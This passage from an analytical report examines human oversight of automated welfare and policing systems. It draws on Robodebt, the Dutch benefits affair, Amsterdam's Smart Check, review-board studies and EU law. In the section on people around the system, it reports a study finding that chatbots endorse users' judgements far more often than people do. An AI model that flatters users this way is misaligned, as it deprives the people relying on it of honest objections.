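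Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the regulator was again questioning whether many of the Dutch tax authorities' selection algorithms were lawful.

### How Robodebt made false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on simple division. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. It had long compared the earnings people reported with the tax office's annual figures. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, a compliance officer used to handle each mismatch by reading the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply pay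 details. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. The new scheme called for 866,857, which would have taken them 43 years at that rate, so DHS planned to do most of them online with little or no human involvement.

By law, a person's benefit depended on what he or she had actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the system divided them evenly among the fortnights. Consider a student who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half:

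| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 each | A$0 each | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the averaged figures make it look as if she hid A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose, for simplicity, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The system then calculates an overpayment of

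13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525

and the scheme's 10% penalty raises this to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. Averaging never changes the total for the year, so a check of annual earnings would not reveal any mistake. The mistake is obvious to anyone who asks the student when she worked.

DHS left recipients to correct the figures by explaining the discrepancy online, and it used the average if they did not. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved house since they last claimed. Others could not produce payslips from as long as five years earlier, although DHS's website told people to keep them for six months. DHS also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

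### What happened to the warnings

Several people recognised the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. DHS tested the method that year, and the results clearly revealed the problem. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy experts, lawyers or outsiders.

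The Law Society Journal notes no evidence that DSS passed its lawyers' advice to DHS in 2014. But in January 2015 DSS told DHS plainly that the scheme would require a change in the law. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, then removed the words "averaging", "smoothing" and "apportioning" from a draft briefing for the minister. The version the minister signed mentioned that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither this nor averaging, and stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015.

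*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the scheme went fully online in September 2016 and was under heavy public criticism by the end of that year. Staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and in February 2017 she wrote to the head of DHS. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired that July, according to The Canberra Times.

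The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but the scheme continued. Each ruling could cancel the debt of the person who appealed, while the system kept applying the same calculation to everyone else. The people reviewing individual files had understood the general fault, but the department failed to treat their decisions as evidence about the whole scheme.

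The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme as a whole and wrongly concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The reason became clearer in March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

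Lawyers in both departments did not stop the scheme either. In September 2017, the DSS legal team sought advice to justify averaging when others were already questioning whether it was lawful. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that the royal commission into the scheme later described the in-house legal teams as "compromised".

Averaging ended after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. In November, the government announced that it would no longer base debts on averages alone. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, according to The New Daily (2023). Other figures are higher because they count different things. Templeman (2023), a member of parliament, said the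 government had unlawfully raised A$1.8 billion in debts against about 435,000 people, whether or not it collected them. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims. Wong (2024) reported in *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* that a separate inquiry found 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

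### Who knew and who could act

In the Dutch affair, the officials who checked applications did not know that nationality had affected the scores. The people who maintained the model knew that it used nationality but kept the indicator until it stopped being useful. The daycare centre in Almere could see which parents were losing their benefits, but it had no authority over the tax office and could only report its concerns.

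In Australia, the people with the right knowledge lacked authority. The DSS lawyers could advise, Taylor could write to her superiors, and the tribunal could rule on the debt in front of it, but none of them could stop the scheme. Cabinet could have stopped it, but the proposal it approved concealed the problem. The Ombudsman had access to the departments and the standing to object publicly, but received misleading information. Epistemic access and causal power belonged to different people, except for some senior officials who had a good deal of both. The findings against Withnell and Wilson suggest that these officials lacked the intention to use them properly.

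Both accounts come from inquiries that began after the harm was known. Hindsight is a smaller problem for Robodebt, because the legal advice and the 95% figure date from 2014, before the scheme had produced any debts. The Dutch evidence is weaker on this point, because it shows that officials could not see the reason for a selection, but not what they would have done if they had seen it.

The Dutch case supports the main idea of premise 3, that supervisors need context to catch a fault, since officials could hardly object to an indicator they did not know about. But the indicator and the data needed to compare the groups were both part of the system, so neither counts as context in the critics' sense. A case reviewer may have plenty of context and still miss a fault because she lacks information that a staff statistician could give her. The premise should therefore cover technical and statistical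 information as well as context, which makes it a poor argument for replacing the specialists.

Robodebt is consistent with premise 3, which states only what a supervisor needs to recognise a fault. But it counts against the hope that recognition will lead to a remedy, because many people recognised this fault and the scheme still lasted more than four years.

### Would better-informed reviewers have prevented the harm?

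In the Netherlands, listing the reasons for each score in the applicant's file might have prevented some of the harm. An official who knew the law could then have reported the nationality indicator years before the regulator did. Reporting it would have mattered more than overriding the system for one applicant, because an override would have left the indicator in place for the next month's hundred applicants. But the model probably never scored most of the 42,000 affected parents. For them, and for anyone the model selected for legitimate reasons, the greatest harm came from rules that turned a missing signature into a debt of thousands of euros. Even a well-informed official could not have done much about that while having to apply those rules.

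In Australia, more information would have done little to help the remaining officers, because the scheme had removed them from most decisions. The old reviews had largely prevented this kind of mistake. An officer who telephoned the student's employer would have learned that she had not worked in the second half of the year. The officer's duty to make enquiries before raising a debt protected people as much as the officer's knowledge did. DHS dropped that duty because the expected savings depended on removing it.

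Careful review of every case would have been slow, but a supervisor of the whole scheme could have stopped the scheme with much less work. The 95% figure was enough to show them that averaging was unreliable, and the legal advice that it needed a new law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would bring such knowledge to people with authority. It wanted departments to attach legal advice to their Cabinet proposals, alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and give frontline staff a way to report problems. It also proposed a body to audit both the fairness and the technical aspects of automated decisions.

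These measures would help most against ignorance. They would help less against officials who edit a briefing to hide what they know, unless the people with the knowledge can report to someone above those officials. A mixed review board in 2014 could have brought the lawyers and compliance officers together to consider the 95% figure, but if it had reported only to the managers who were promoting the scheme, Cabinet might still have received a proposal that did not mention averaging.

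## What review by several disciplines adds

The case for mixed review boards rests on the premise that people from other disciplines supply context that specialists lack. People from different disciplines do know different things; lawyers, for example, know more law than statisticians. But what a mixed board finds also depends on whether its members overlook different things and tell one another what they notice.

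### How much three reviewers can find

Suppose three people examine the design of the benefits office's scoring system, and each would catch 30% of its faults alone. If one reviewer's missing a fault makes it no more likely that the others miss it too, all three miss it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Together they catch

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66% of the faults. If they all notice the same ones, they catch 30%, and the office has paid two of them for nothing.

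A mixed group could do even better than 66%. A lawyer, a social worker and a statistician who each catch a different 30% would find 90% between them. But people with different training often read the same documents. Suppose half of the faults leave no trace in those documents, and each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% of all faults, but together they catch only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468

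A fourth reviewer would raise this to just 49%. It would be better to give the existing three reviewers the missing documents, such as the list of inputs that officials in the Dutch childcare benefits affair never saw.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose 10 of the system's 100 design choices are faulty, and each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. If one reviewer finds 3 of the faulty choices on average and objects to 4.5 of the 90 sound ones, three independent reviewers would together find 6.6 faulty choices and object to 12.8 sound ones. Somebody then has to separate the valid objections from the false alarms, which takes time and some knowledge of every field involved.

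### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from American medicine in which two kinds of knowledge were combined. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network, a type of model that people cannot easily interpret. It scored 0.86 on a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where chance is 0.5, and a simpler statistical model scored 0.77.

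Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of readable rules. One of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Medically this made no sense, but it was a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. The records therefore showed

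P(death | asthma, intensive treatment)

whereas a hospital deciding whom to send home needed

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the rule improved the predictions. Explaining where the asthma patients had gone took clinical knowledge. Yet clinicians could question the pattern only because one of the models represented it in words. The researchers needed an understanding of neural networks to reason that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, and perhaps other dangerous ones that nobody could see. They therefore decided not to use it on patients.

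The case supports premise 4 better than most, because the discovery came before any patient was harmed. But it is only one case, so it does not show how often clinicians would catch such a pattern or reject a surprising but sound one.

### Whose errors go together

Reviewers with different backgrounds may still make the same mistakes. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured this with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's math performance from biographical details and applied it to 20,000 people whose test results the researchers knew.

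The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others data with realistic gaps. Some of the engineers whose data had gaps also received a reminder about bias, and others received both the reminder and a plain guide to correcting for the gaps. The gaps caused most of the bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it.

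Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who did well on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But engineers' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men tended to be wrong about the same people, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

The reason is a standard result about averages. If two engineers' errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

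σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

Averaging two reviewers' estimates removes 10% of the variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 40% if the correlation is 0.2. But if both reviewers underestimate women by five points, their average does too. Combining reviewers from different disciplines can therefore reduce errors that differ between them, but not a bias they share, including one that comes from their common data.

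All of these people were engineers, so the experiment concerns demographic groups rather than disciplines. The researchers also combined the predictions by computer, so no engineer had to persuade a colleague.

### What groups leave unsaid

Members of a board have to persuade one another, and psychologists have found that groups are poor at using what only one member knows. In an experiment that Garold Stasser and William Titus reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. That candidate was chosen by 83% of the groups when every member had all the information, but by 18% when the researchers divided the candidate's strengths among the members so that each saw only a few. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile,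 because members can see the best choice only by pooling what they know.

A board at the benefits office could face the same difficulty. Suppose its three members all know that the scoring system is cheap, accurate and ready to launch, and each also knows two drawbacks from their own field that the others don't know. Each member sees three reasons to approve the system and two to reject it, but together they know six reasons to reject it. If they begin by comparing opinions, they will find that they agree and may stop there.

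Stasser and Titus later described the problem with a simple model. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the group hears it with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the three members has an independent 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only the lawyer knows comes up 30%. The same arithmetic that makes independent reviewers valuable therefore makes the group more likely to discuss what everyone already knew than what only one member knew.

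Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. By their estimate, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. Most of these studies gave short tasks to groups of strangers, and a lawyer whose job is to raise legal issues may speak up more readily than a student who holds a fact the others lack. A 1995 experiment by Stasser and two colleagues supports this possibility. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues to a fictional murder when everyone knew which member was the expert on which suspect. Telling only the experts did not have this effect.

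### A condition for research money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has examined AI research proposals since 2020. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce those risks. After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two ESR panelists read each proposal, usually one from the applicants' broad field and one from a complementary field. They comment in writing and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the hardest cases. The institute makes the final decision but releases no money until the process is complete.

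Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, with 41 proposals. The panel included computer scientists, doctors, historians and philosophers. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned:

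| Issue | Projects whose applicants raised it | Projects on which the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or users | 18 | 6 |
| Involving a range of people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel most commonly added harm to particular groups, which applicants had often left out. The right-hand column counts only new issues, so it doesn't show how often the panel and the applicants would have missed the same issues if they had worked separately. Two more computer scientists might also have added something to 26 projects because they were new readers.

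One team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. Panelists pointed out that the tutor could score well by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting poorer students, who drop out more often. A technical metric can hide this kind of fault. After the panel raised the problem, the team agreed to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project.

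The panel also raised false alarms. It asked researchers who studied sea levels how they would share their findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researchers explained that people living near an ice sheet do not necessarily experience a greater change in sea level, and the panel accepted this. A board that still required a documented answer would have wasted the researchers' time.

In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review process had influenced their project's design. Stanford University reports a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, though one was considering rebuilding the project around privacy. Six others expected the process to shape projects that had barely begun. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measurements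 from before the review. Some applicants had chosen the grant because of the review.

By late 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to a letter from Stanford's AI institute to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). One was for an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. The applicants had realised that somebody could use it to design poisons, but the panel found their safeguards too weak. The applicants consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR, which then developed a framework for such cases.

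Reviewers have less influence when the work is finished and they control only its publication. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced 446 flagged papers that their authors later resubmitted elsewhere or released in a new version after a rejection or withdrawal. In 217, the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in methods or procedures.

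Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next panel might well not raise it. The 17% does not measure uncorrected harm, since some flags may have been mistaken and some authors may have abandoned a harmful project. It also should not be compared with Stanford's 58%, which rests on researchers' own impressions. A closer comparison is the four of 16 interviewees who could name a change, a share not much higher than 17%.

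### A police committee that can only advise

West Midlands Police in England has had a data ethics committee since 2019. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, describe its members as academics from fields such as law, computer science and philosophy, along with lay people and police representatives. Every three months, the force's data scientists present projects to the committee, such as a model of the risk of reoffending. The committee, which has no budget or powers of its own, gives advice, and the chief constable or the elected police and crime commissioner decides.

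The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records the committee's 2020 review of a national project that used algorithms to identify modern slavery. The developers had written that there were "no plans" to share the results with immigration authorities. The committee welcomed the model's performance but objected that "no plans" was not a commitment. The developers replied that they had meant to make clear that the model was a police tool. The difference between having no plans to share the results and committing not to could matter a great deal to a victim who has no right to stay in the country, and no measure of the model's accuracy would reflect it.

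Based partly on 26 interviews, Oswald and colleagues conclude that such a committee can improve both the validity and the responsible use of police AI, but only under demanding conditions. Members need time to understand the technical and legal issues, and operational officers have to explain how the force will use the results. The community must be genuinely represented, and senior leaders have to support the committee visibly. Northumbria University, where Oswald works, calls the committee "a leading example". Oswald led the study and has chaired the committee from the start, so the favourable verdict is not independent. The study also did not compare the force with a similar one that had no committee.

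Other forces are adopting the idea anyway. In November, Elworthy (2026) reported in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that independent experts would examine how Cambridgeshire's police use AI.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, went through an unusual amount of review. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Participation Council, which first saw the plan in late 2021, did not approve it. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates.

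In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the public had no democratic control over the algorithm. It also considered the use of everyone's personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the outcome. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which even a right of appeal barely reduced benefit recipients' opposition to such systems. But people who reject a system in principle may have good reasons, and consulting them only about its variables does not address those reasons.

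In May 2022, tests by the city's analysts also showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The analysts ran the same test on the caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. Council members had long believed that the old process discriminated, but they needed statistics to establish which groups it discriminated against.

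The analysts then reweighted past cases in the training data. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, which almost removed the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller or overlapping groups, such as migrant women. His general warning proved right, though for different groups. Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

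In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and the choice of cases hardly improved. But according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The platform describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

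The pilot was probably too small to settle the question of bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 18% of men and 22% of women, a relative difference of 22%. The city would have needed about 1,560 applications from each sex to detect that difference, by the formula already applied to the benefits office's flagging rates. If the rates were 9% and 11%, it would have needed about 3,520. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore have been due to chance.

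In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The council had demanded an end to the project 20 months earlier. Its objections changed the list of inputs, but the project ended because the figures were disappointing and a politician would have had to defend them. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

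The Amsterdam case is good evidence that different people notice different faults. A bias test would not have shown that the city was using too much personal data for too little benefit, and benefit recipients could not have calculated the model's error rates. But finding these faults did not make the process fairer. The city returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions had shown bias against women and Dutch applicants. It also discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

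### Objections to review boards

Critics can point to Amsterdam and the West Midlands, where boards saw problems but had no power to correct them. But a board with a veto might block useful work over speculative harms. At least one member of Stanford's ESR panel wanted to veto several projects. Most of the researchers interviewed there accepted that the panel should be able to reject an especially harmful proposal, but several engineers worried that it would start weighing social good against scientific merit. Withholding money until applicants have given a satisfactory answer is a compromise that gives them a reason to take the panel seriously while leaving the final decision with the institute.

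A board can also shield a project from criticism without improving it. In the Stanford survey, 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, while 58% thought it had influenced the design. The review may have reduced criticism by removing faults, but researchers can also feel safer after a review that changed nothing. In Amsterdam, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register listed several completed impact assessments and stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, a claim the pilot later cast doubt on. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and a long list of approvals makes that illusion more convincing.

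Members of a board can leave the work to one another, just as separate layers of oversight can, and the group may then do worse than one person who knows that nobody else will look. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch 30% of faults alone but only 10% as part of a group. Together they would then catch

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or 27%. Three independent reviewers do better than a single careful one only if each still catches more than about 11%. Giving each member a separate part of the system to answer for should help, because nobody can then assume that a colleague has covered it.

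Review can also delay useful tools, by months if the committee meets only every three months. Stanford HAI acknowledges that extra review takes more time and expertise. Bernstein and colleagues expect that junior staff could screen out about half of the proposals as low-risk before busy professors read them. Late review can also waste effort. One Stanford researcher could not act on the panel's advice about collecting data because it came after the data had been collected.

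Reviewers who cannot follow the technical work may ask irrelevant questions or accept whatever the developers tell them. Stanford's practice of pairing a reader from the field with one from outside it is a sensible response, as the question about sea levels suggests. Experts can also be narrow. One author interviewed by Nishi and colleagues complained that computer science reviewers had focused on one aspect of the paper and missed the larger picture.

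### The people around the system

Many of these objections apply to boards that meet the developers only a few times a year. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that this distance is the real weakness. Policies on oversight usually treat expertise as something a professional has and applies to a machine. Banks draws on research in fields such as radiology and policing to argue that people produce expertise through their dealings with one another. The quality of oversight would then depend on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect.

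If this is right, a confident score can damage oversight even when it is accurate, because a caseworker with a number may stop consulting colleagues. Banks adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, citing a study in which leading language models endorsed people's judgements 49% more often than other people did. A caseworker who consults a chatbot instead of a colleague would hear fewer objections.

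Banks argues from theory and does not test whether closer relations lead people to catch more faults. The argument also conflicts with the need for independence, because people who work together every day learn from one another but also come to share assumptions and miss the same things. In Amsterdam the problem was too little contact, since the Participation Council stopped engaging with the developers after six months. An office can get some of the benefits of both closeness and independence by having reviewers write down their concerns separately before discussing them.

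### Which features have evidence behind them

The best-supported feature of review by several disciplines is a procedure that brings out what only one member knows. In randomized laboratory experiments, groups often failed to share such knowledge, and telling everyone who was the expert on what helped bring it out. Separate written comments, which Stanford uses, are a reasonable way to apply this, though nobody has tested them on boards that review automated systems.

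The evidence for reviewing early, and for giving reviewers control over something the developers need, is weaker but consistent. Stanford's panel had both advantages and obtained specific commitments, while ICLR's reviewers had little effect once they lost their influence over publication. But the two institutions differ, and Stanford did not randomly assign projects to early or late review.

Amsterdam's experience supports including affected people, because the city removed age from its model on the council's advice before using it on real applicants. The same case supports giving reviewers access to error rates for each group. One case is not enough to establish how often either measure would help, or whether a good lawyer would have objected to age without the council.

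Premise 4 most needs a controlled comparison of mixed panels with equally large panels of technical specialists, but no such comparison appears to exist. The panels would need the same documents and the same amount of time, because otherwise any advantage could come from extra reading. People from several professions and some affected people would also have to agree beforehand on which faults to plant.

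Such a trial need not be very large. If mixed panels caught 66% of the planted faults and specialist panels caught 47%, the trial would need about 100 chances to catch a fault for each type of panel, according to the standard sample-size formula. Ten panels of each type, each examining a system with ten faults, would provide that many, but the researchers would want more panels because a panel that catches one fault tends to be more likely to catch others. The benefits office could borrow the trial's materials to find out what its own reviewers miss before choosing whom to hire.

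## What the law requires of supervisors

Before hiring reviewers, the benefits office has to find out what the law requires of them. Most rules on human oversight are fairly clear about what supervisors must be able to do, such as override a decision, but much vaguer about what they must know. A short course from the supplier may be enough if the reviewers only have to understand the software, but if they have to recognise discrimination, the office needs someone who knows the law and something about the applicants.

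### Decisions that are not "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has several exceptions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed laws, restrict solely automated decisions or protect the people subject to them.

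Read literally, Article 22 does not require a supervisor to know anything. A decision stops being solely automated once a person takes part in it, so the office could avoid the rule by paying someone to tick "proceed" on every file. Green warns that such laws may encourage offices to do this.

In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, narrowed this loophole with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". According to Green, reviewers need the authority and competence to override the system, and they must weigh its recommendation alongside everything else relevant to the decision.

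Reviewing a decision takes more than technical knowledge. Whether four changes of address are suspicious depends partly on whether the applicant was evicted, and whether a request for an interpreter may count against someone depends on discrimination law. A reviewer who knows neither the applicant's history nor the law can't weigh these facts. But the guidance concerns individual decisions, so a reviewer could follow it in every case without the formula changing.

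The Working Party and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in guidance from 2020, also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But how often a reviewer agrees with or overrides the system is weak evidence of what the reviewer knows. If 2% of a system's decisions are faulty, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, while one who overrides 5% of decisions at random agrees 95% of the time and so looks more independent.

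Twelve of the laws in the survey let people ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. Green objects that this leaves it to people the decision has already harmed to request a review, and many of them won't know they have the right. An applicant whose payments have stopped might ask the benefits office to look again, but she would have no reason to mention the interpreter variable, so the second reviewer would have to think of it unprompted.

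Other policies require human discretion. Canada's 2021 directive on automated decisions requires human intervention at specific points in federal decisions with a high or very high impact, and "the final decision must be made by a human". This wording doesn't specify what that person has to know. Seven of the 41 documents, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, go further and call for "meaningful" involvement. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. Supervisors can disagree with the algorithm, they understand how it works, and they consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Only the third element clearly requires supervisors to have context.

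### What supervisors must know under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

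Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's website, the provider must enable supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The knowledge required by this list concerns the system and people's reactions to it, but not the law, the lives of the people affected or the aims of the organisation.

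The same article gives oversight the broader purpose of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite" the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which deal with problems such as bias and poor accuracy. Supervisors are therefore supposed to catch the risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. Non-technical anomalies are likely to be a large part of these risks, so someone who understood only the software could not do the job.

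The word "anomaly" in Article 14 can be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only technical irregularities, which fits the words next to it, "dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The broad reading also covers discriminatory patterns, because discrimination threatens a fundamental right. The broad reading fits the article's purpose better, but even it hardly covers strategic faults. A scoring system that wastes the council's money on forgotten forms may not endanger anyone's health, safety or rights, so the council would have to look for that problem on its own initiative.

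The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office, as a deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If "necessary" means necessary for protecting fundamental rights, the office would break this rule by appointing a reviewer who knows no discrimination law. But deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, and an office might argue that a competent supervisor only needs to be able to follow them. On that reading, if the instructions only describe error messages and the stop button, nobody in the office would be required to consider evictions.

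Another part of Article 26 could do more for applicants. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A reviewer could start this process by reporting the interpreter variable, but the duty depends on somebody recognising the risk.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. In the benefits office, six months of logs would cover about 5,000 applications, more than enough to reveal a difference between flagging rates of 8% and 4% in two groups of equal size. But an applicant's appeal may take longer than six months, so an office that kept its logs only for the minimum period could lose the evidence of how a disputed score was produced. The Act also requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so it may well need to be longer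 than six months.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's carelessness but not against ignorance that both share. National or EU lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although a mistaken match can do some of its worst harm in these areas.

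*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make supervisors aware of automation bias is hard to enforce and falls too heavily on providers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many files a reviewer has to finish each day. An inspector would also struggle to prove that a reviewer was unaware of the bias. A signed training record would suggest awareness, but the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had read a clear warning and still passed on the AI's discrimination.

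### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, neither article applies yet.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
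|---|---|
| New system in a listed field, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system covered by the EU's product safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | Only after a significant change to its design |

An older system is one that came onto the market or into use before the relevant starting date. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 could sell the same design to new employers in 2031, and neither the company nor those employers would have to meet these duties. A council that launches a benefits system in 2027 has until August 2030 to meet them. The GDPR's restrictions apply in the meantime.

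The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. They must consider the context in which the system will be used and the people it will be used on. The new duty therefore comes closer than Article 14 to requiring social knowledge, but it would be hard to show that an office had breached it.

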